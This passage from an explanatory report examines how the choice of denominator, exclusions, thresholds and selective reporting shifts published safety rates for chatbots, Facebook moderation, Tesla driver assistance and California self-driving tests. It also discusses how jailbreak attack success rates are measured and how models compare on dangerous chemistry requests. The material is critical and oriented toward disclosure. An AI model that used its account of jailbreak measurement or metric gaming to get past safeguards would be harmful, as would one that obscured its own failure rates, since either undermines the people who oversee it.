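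*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses the original model instead of an altered one. The model begins many answers, and its internal activity is used to judge which ones are heading towards harm. The method then samples more continuations of those answers and adjusts the sample weights to match. In the paper's tests on safety tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

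*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few initial runs to decide which prompts to run more times. This helps developers find failures to fix, but the share of failures among the selected prompts isn't an estimate of the rate in real use.

To estimate a rate for real traffic with any of these methods, a company has to average the probabilities over a representative sample of its users' requests. Repeated sampling can reveal that a common request has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. But if the model always gives a harmful answer to a request that only one user in 10 million makes, repeated sampling will miss it unless that request is in the sample.

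## How the choice of valid prompts changes the reported rate, and how to detect it

The example log yields at least six correct harmful-output rates for the same chatbot in the same week.

| Valid events | Number | Harmful | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 5,000,000 | 337 | 0.0067% |
| Conversations, without deliberate attempts | 998,000 | 237 | 0.024% |
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 337 | 0.034% |
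| Conversations on sensitive subjects | 28,000 | 140 | 0.5% |
| Sensitive subjects and deliberate attempts | 30,000 | 240 | 0.8% |
| Deliberate attempts only | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

The highest rate is about 740 times the lowest. The company could correctly advertise that 99.993% of messages were safe, while a critic could correctly warn that one attack in 20 succeeded.

### Ways to lower a rate without making the system safer

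Each change in the table below can lower a published rate while the system stays the same. Most also have legitimate uses, so the signs are reasons to ask for more data and don't prove deception.

| Change | Sign in a published report | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless traffic | Valid events grow much faster than users | Compare rates for each type of request |
| Drop a hostile or weak category | A category from the last report is missing | Ask for the number of excluded events and their rate |
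| Switch to a smaller unit | "Replies" replaces "conversations" | Calculate both rates for the same period |
| Discard inconvenient outcomes as invalid | There are fewer graded outputs than prompts | Apply the same exclusion rule to safe outputs |
| Raise the severity cut-off | A new cut-off appears alongside new results | Ask for the number of outputs at each severity level |
| Retire a test that shows failure | A test disappears without a final score | Run the new model on the old test |
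| Train on the test prompts | Scores are far better on public tests than on similar private ones | Write new prompts to the same specification |
| Report only relative change | A percentage reduction has no starting rate | Ask for both rates and the counts behind them |

Suppose the company adds a million automated requests to reformat text, none of which produces harm. The log still has 337 harmful conversations, but now out of 2,000,000, so the overall rate halves from 33.7 to 16.9 per 100,000. The requests may be a real part of the company's business, but the rates for ordinary, sensitive and hostile conversations haven't changed.

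Discarding outcomes is harder to spot because each decision can look reasonable. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful replies to 1,000 test prompts, a rate of 5%. Staff reread those 50 and discard 20 because the prompts were ambiguous, which leaves 30 out of 980, or 3.1%. But they don't reread the 950 safe replies. If 40% of those also came from ambiguous prompts, the same rule would remove another 380 and leave 30 harmful replies out of 600, which is 5% again. In that case, the reported rate fell only because staff applied the rule only to the harmful replies.

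A company might have a good reason to raise the severity cut-off, such as clinicians concluding that most replies at level 4 were appropriate. In that case, it can publish the rate at both cut-offs.

Retiring a saturated test is reasonable, but choosing which tests to drop based on the new model's results misleads readers. If a developer runs two equally safe models on ten tests, the new one will look better on about five by chance. If the developer publishes only those five, the new model will seem safer on every published test.

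Training a model on test prompts can lower its failure rate on the test without lowering its failure rate on new requests. Suppose a model fails on 10% of one kind of request, and its developer trains it on 800 of the 1,000 prompts in a public test until it passes all 800. If the training doesn't generalize to other prompts, the model still fails about 20 of the remaining 200. Its failure rate on the test is now about 2%, but its failure rate on new requests of the same kind is still 10%. Training on similar requests is a legitimate way to improve safety if failures on new prompts also fall.

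A relative change can hide how few cases it is based on. If a company finds four harmful conversations in one sample and two in a later sample of the same size, it can report a 50% reduction. If the true rate had not changed, the second sample would still contain two or fewer of the six cases about a third of the time.

Small changes in what is counted can add up to a large change in the rate. If the company excludes deliberate attempts, adds the million formatting requests and counts messages instead of conversations, it has 237 harmful events among 5,990,000 messages (assuming each formatting request is a single message). The rate falls 88%, from 33.7 to 4.0 per 100,000, even though the chatbot's replies are the same.

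### Ways to raise a rate

A critic or the inventor of an attack can use the same choices to raise the reported rate. In the example log, a critic could count only the deliberate attempts that got through the filter described earlier and report a rate of 20%, almost 600 times the rate for all conversations. The figure would be accurate for those attempts but badly misleading as a description of ordinary use.

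Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison between an attack method given 392 tries and another given one. The second method had produced 500 versions of its attack text for each prompt, but the researchers who ran the comparison tested only the last version. They could have tested 392 of the 500 and counted a success if any of them worked.

A grader's mistakes can also make one kind of attack look more successful than it is. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a prompt to confuse the model, which may then write a rambling answer that the grader wrongly marks as harmful. In one of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the grader flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker. The researchers filtered those replies out, which lowered the attack success rate and made it more accurate.

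Readers often can't detect such problems. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from the released code. Nobody can recalculate the rate unless the original researchers recorded each attempt in detail, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

### Facebook's proactive rate

In October 2021, press reports based on leaked documents questioned how well Facebook dealt with hate speech. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, responded for the company with two figures. Of the hate speech Facebook removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of the content people viewed.

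The first figure is the proactive rate, which Meta's *Proactive rate* defines as

proactive rate = content acted on before any user report / all content acted on

Hate speech that nobody finds is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the proactive rate. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful items. Facebook finds and removes 970 itself, and removes another 30 after users report them. The proactive rate is 970 of 1,000, or 97%, although 9,000 items are still online. If users then reported another 970 and Facebook removed those too, the rate would fall to 49%, even though the company had removed almost twice as much.

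The proactive rate can also rise when detection stays the same. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link, and Facebook blocks the link before anyone reports it. If Facebook normally acted on a million items and found 900,000 of them itself, this attack would raise the rate from 90% to 99.1%.

The second figure is prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Rosen calls it the most important measure because it shows what people see when Facebook's systems miss something. It also reflects efforts short of removal, such as showing doubtful posts to fewer people. Prevalence had fallen by almost half over three quarters.

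Prevalence is closer to a harmful-output rate, and harmless traffic can dilute it in the same way. If extra views of cooking videos doubled the total number of views, the prevalence of hate speech would halve even if people saw as much of it as before. A reader therefore also needs the total number of views to tell whether people saw less hate speech.

Meta discloses that the proactive rate leaves out violations it failed to detect, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists prevalence and the proactive rate separately. Quoting the 97% as the share of all hate speech that Facebook catches would be a mistake.

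### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla sells cars with two driver-assistance systems, the older Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Both steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver supervises. The company has published crash statistics for them since 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla touts Autopilot’s safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans* (2018) describes its first report, which gave one crash or near miss per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot. The national figure was one crash per 492,000 miles.

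Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less common. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, measured how much this affected the comparison of crash rates between Autopilot and Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of manually driven miles. In a large study of American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile on other roads as on freeways.

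In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures for Autopilot came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. With *f* for the rate on freeways and 2.01*f* for the rate on other roads,

0.93*f* + (0.07 × 2.01*f*) = 23.9

which gives an *f* of about 22.3. The drivers in the large study did only 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix of roads, the rate for Autopilot would be

(0.28 × 22.3) + (0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3) ≈ 39

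The same adjustment barely changes the rate for manual driving, which rises from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters that Goodall analyzed, the average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of the quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate. The adjustment is approximate because the shares of freeway driving come from a study of just 28 cars, mostly around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that the 2.01 ratio also holds for Autopilot.

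In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer made a stronger claim, that a car using FSD was ten times safer, but this comparison had a different flaw. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes in the federal data in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), redid the comparison for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using either system traveled about three times as far between such crashes as the average car.

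Benedetti cautioned that even this doesn't show that FSD is three times safer than the average driver. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Drivers can also switch FSD off when traffic becomes difficult. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it. If FSD puts the car in a dangerous position and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, Tesla wouldn't attribute that crash to FSD.

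In November 2025 Tesla stopped including Autopilot in its figures for FSD and lowered its claim to seven times fewer crashes, or a reduction of about 85%. It also began reporting highways separately. Koopman, an engineering professor who studies the safety of self-driving cars, calls this separate reporting a good start in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, although Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear. Koopman also shows how much the result depends on the comparison group.

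| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | Miles with FSD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 1.5 million | 8.9 million | 5.9 |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 5 million | 8.9 million | 1.8 |

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid". By that standard, the second row is the better estimate of what FSD adds, though drivers may still use FSD on easier roads. Tesla defends its national figure by saying that it chose, from three federal databases, the one whose crashes were closest in severity to its own. That is a reasonable way to choose a database, but Reuters found that this one also records whether an airbag deployed.

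Some of the errors could make Tesla look worse. The company notes that people don't report an estimated 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, which makes the average American driver look safer. But Tesla's own count also has gaps, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might find FSD either safer or more dangerous than driving without it.

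Tesla's critics need a denominator too. Former employees who labeled video for the company told Reuters that they had seen FSD hit animals and nearly hit children. If their accounts are accurate, such failures happen, but the employees saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those clips.

### California's disengagement reports

In a disengagement, the safety driver of a self-driving test car takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. From 2014, California required companies to report their disengagements and test miles every year, and observers used the figures to rank the companies. The latest reports cover more than 9 million miles from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

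Companies had a lot of control over both the numerator and the denominator of the disengagement rate. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) describes the effect on the numerator. Apple's test cars had one disengagement every 1.1 miles when every case counted, but one every 2,005 miles under the company's revised threshold, which covered only "important" disengagements. The new threshold improved the reported figure by a factor of about 1,800. There was no standard definition, so readers could not tell whether Apple's competitors had already applied a similar threshold.

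The miles in the denominator of a self-driving car company's disengagement rate depended on where it chose to test. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, said a company that wanted to look better could "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and test seriously elsewhere. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 50,000 miles on freeways. After 10,000 city miles, it has about 10 disengagements. Adding 90,000 freeway miles adds about two more, so the average improves from one per 1,000 miles to about one per 8,500 with no change to the software.

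Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports a similar complaint from Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise. Vogt said the metric led companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. Safety drivers at Cruise sometimes took over only as a courtesy to other road users, so a more considerate company could have a worse rate.

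Companies' opinions of the metric also changed over time. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had fallen by 50%, to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles. A year later, Waymo said that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities (Claims Journal, 2020). A DMV spokesman agreed that the state had never intended the reports for comparing companies.

California dropped the disengagement reports in rules it adopted in April 2026 because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a test driver's takeover only when it responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes takeovers made out of courtesy or precaution, as the industry had wanted, but someone still has to decide whether a takeover was precautionary. If a driver brakes because the car seems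 about to run a red light, the company could classify the takeover as a precaution or as a response to a malfunction.

### Selective reporting on leaderboards

A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their scores on a test. A developer can improve its place by testing many versions of a model privately and submitting only the one with the best score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 1,000 prompts each, and every version has a true harmful-output rate of 5%. Chance typically moves each measured rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 3.7%. A rival that submits a single version with a true rate of 4.5% will usually rank lower, even though its model is safer.

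To detect this, the organizers can ask how many versions the developer tested and then run the submitted version on new prompts, where its rate should return to about 5%. They can also require developers to publish the results for every version tested. Yu and colleagues warn that relying on fixed metrics invites gaming, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

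### Honest scoping and manipulation

A narrow valid set can make a system look better, even when nobody intends to deceive, but it is often the most useful kind. Ewerlöf describes a news website where one team is responsible for the pages readers see, but not for the editors' software. The team counts only breaking-news articles from the previous 24 hours, and an article is good if it appears on the site within a minute of publication. For that quarter, the team leaves out sports, entertainment and updates to existing articles. The team can act on the resulting figure, whereas an average over everything the site publishes would mix the team's delays with other people's.

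The indicator could be 100% even if corrections to old articles took an hour to appear. This is harmless if the team describes the indicator as the speed of new breaking news, but misleading if the company tells advertisers that all its content appears within a minute.

A narrow scope can also be stricter. In the example log, counting only conversations on sensitive subjects gives a rate 15 times as high as counting all conversations. A company can defend its scope more easily if it fixed the rule before seeing the results, labels the rate accurately, keeps the rule even when it makes the results look worse, and measures the excluded events elsewhere.

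To prove manipulation, an investigator would need evidence about the order of events, such as messages showing that staff calculated an unfavorable rate and then changed the rule to improve it. None of the vehicle or platform cases includes such evidence. Meta published a flattering figure together with its limitations and a better measure. Apple's second threshold was favorable, but the full count was also available. Tesla compared airbag crashes with towed vehicles, and two US senators suspected intent, writing to NHTSA that Tesla "may have intentionally chosen" the misleading figure. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Readers can reject an invalid comparison like this one without knowing the company's motive.

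### What a report should disclose

A reader can check a safety rate if the report includes the following:

- *The inclusion rule*, in enough detail for someone else to apply it to the same log.
- *The number of events excluded for each reason*, and how many of those were harmful, if known.
- *The unit*, along with the figures needed to convert it, such as the average number of messages per conversation.
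- *The thresholds*, along with the number of outputs at each severity level.
- *The grader's true and false positive rates*, separately for each system.
- *A dated list of changes* to the rule, prompts, thresholds and grader, with results from before and after each change.
- *The rate under at least one rival definition* that a critic might reasonably prefer.

For example, suppose the company behind the example log had started with 1,102,000 recorded conversations and excluded 102,000 of them.

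| Reason for exclusion | Conversations | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks and tests by safety staff | 40,000 | 900 |
| Server failed before any output or action | 12,000 | 0 |
| Language that the grader cannot assess | 50,000 | Unknown |

From this table, a reader can calculate that including the tests would raise the rate from 33.7 to 119 per 100,000. Excluding them is still right, because they are not real use. Excluding the 50,000 conversations in other languages leaves a more serious gap. If they were harmful at ten times the usual rate, they would contain about 169 harmful conversations, and including them would raise the rate to 48 per 100,000.

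Many published tests don't meet even the first of these requirements. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (34%) explicitly documented their blind spots. This documentation can be as short as a note that a jailbreak test leaves out attacks spread over several messages.

One natural way to compare definitions is to run the same test with and without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most AI companies published only one of these two results for dangerous capabilities. They argue that a model may appear safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous. In their own tests, GPT-4o complied with about 50% of dangerous chemistry requests, while OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15%. But o1 answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly,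 compared with 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone who got past both models' safeguards would therefore probably get more useful help from o1, and the compliance rates alone would not show this difference.

A report should also give the rate for each group of people it covers. Santoro argues that combining patients of every race, gender and insurance status in one medical denominator would itself conceal bias. Suppose an AI system contributes to harm in 1% of decisions about 9,000 patients from one group and 5% of decisions about 1,000 patients from another, with one decision per patient. The overall rate is 1.4%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the second group faces five times the risk of the first.

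### What outside evaluators could verify

Disclosure lets readers check the arithmetic, but they still have to trust the counts. An evaluator with access to a company's records and unreleased models could check much more:

- *The valid set*, by applying the written rule to the raw log and comparing the result with the company's.
- *The exclusions*, by reading a random sample of what the company left out.
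- *The labels*, by having people regrade outputs without knowing which model produced them.
- *The order of events*, by comparing the date of each rule change with the date when staff first saw the results.
- *Unpublished tests*, by looking through the records of every test the company ran.
- *Training data*, by searching it for the test prompts.

Checking even a small sample of excluded conversations can limit how much the exclusion could have changed the reported rate. Suppose an evaluator who reads the relevant languages checks 3,000 of the 50,000 conversations that the company's grader could not assess, and finds no harmful outputs. By the rule of three, the harmful-output rate among the 50,000 is probably below 0.1%, which would mean at most about 50 harmful conversations. Including all 50,000 would then raise the overall rate to no more than about 37 per 100,000.

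Access to the model matters as well as access to the log. Bowen and colleagues could not test unprotected models, so they used a public set of chemistry questions instead. They recommend giving government AI security institutes access to the unprotected models under strict security.

An evaluator inside the company still can't check conversations that the company never recorded, or find out what users did with the answers. If the company decides which records the evaluator sees, the sample may have the same bias as the published rate. The evaluator therefore needs to draw the sample independently and be free to publish an unfavorable result.

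### Whether the law requires a denominator

Most of the AI reporting rules that Santoro discusses concern individual incidents. Santoro concluded in April 2026 that neither the incident provisions of the European Union's AI Act, nor a reporting framework under development at the OECD, nor American work on reporting for medical devices had solved the denominator problem. US federal rules on AI in healthcare require organizations to describe things like training data and how they manage bias, but Santoro argues that nobody can audit a system for fairness from these descriptions without rates.

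Even for self-driving cars, which Santoro treats as the exception, the federal data are incomplete. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but the Office of Senator Markey (2026) points out that it does not require them to report how many vehicles they operate or how many miles those vehicles travel. NHTSA acknowledges that it has not adjusted the crash data for exposure, and describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The crash reports alone therefore can't show whether Tesla's claimed rates are correct. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, as well as the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

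California now requires a denominator for autonomous vehicle failures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must report vehicle miles traveled, along with system failures, hard braking and immobilized vehicles. The state can use these figures to calculate each company's failures per mile. To compare companies fairly, it would also need to know how many of those miles were on freeways and how many on city streets.
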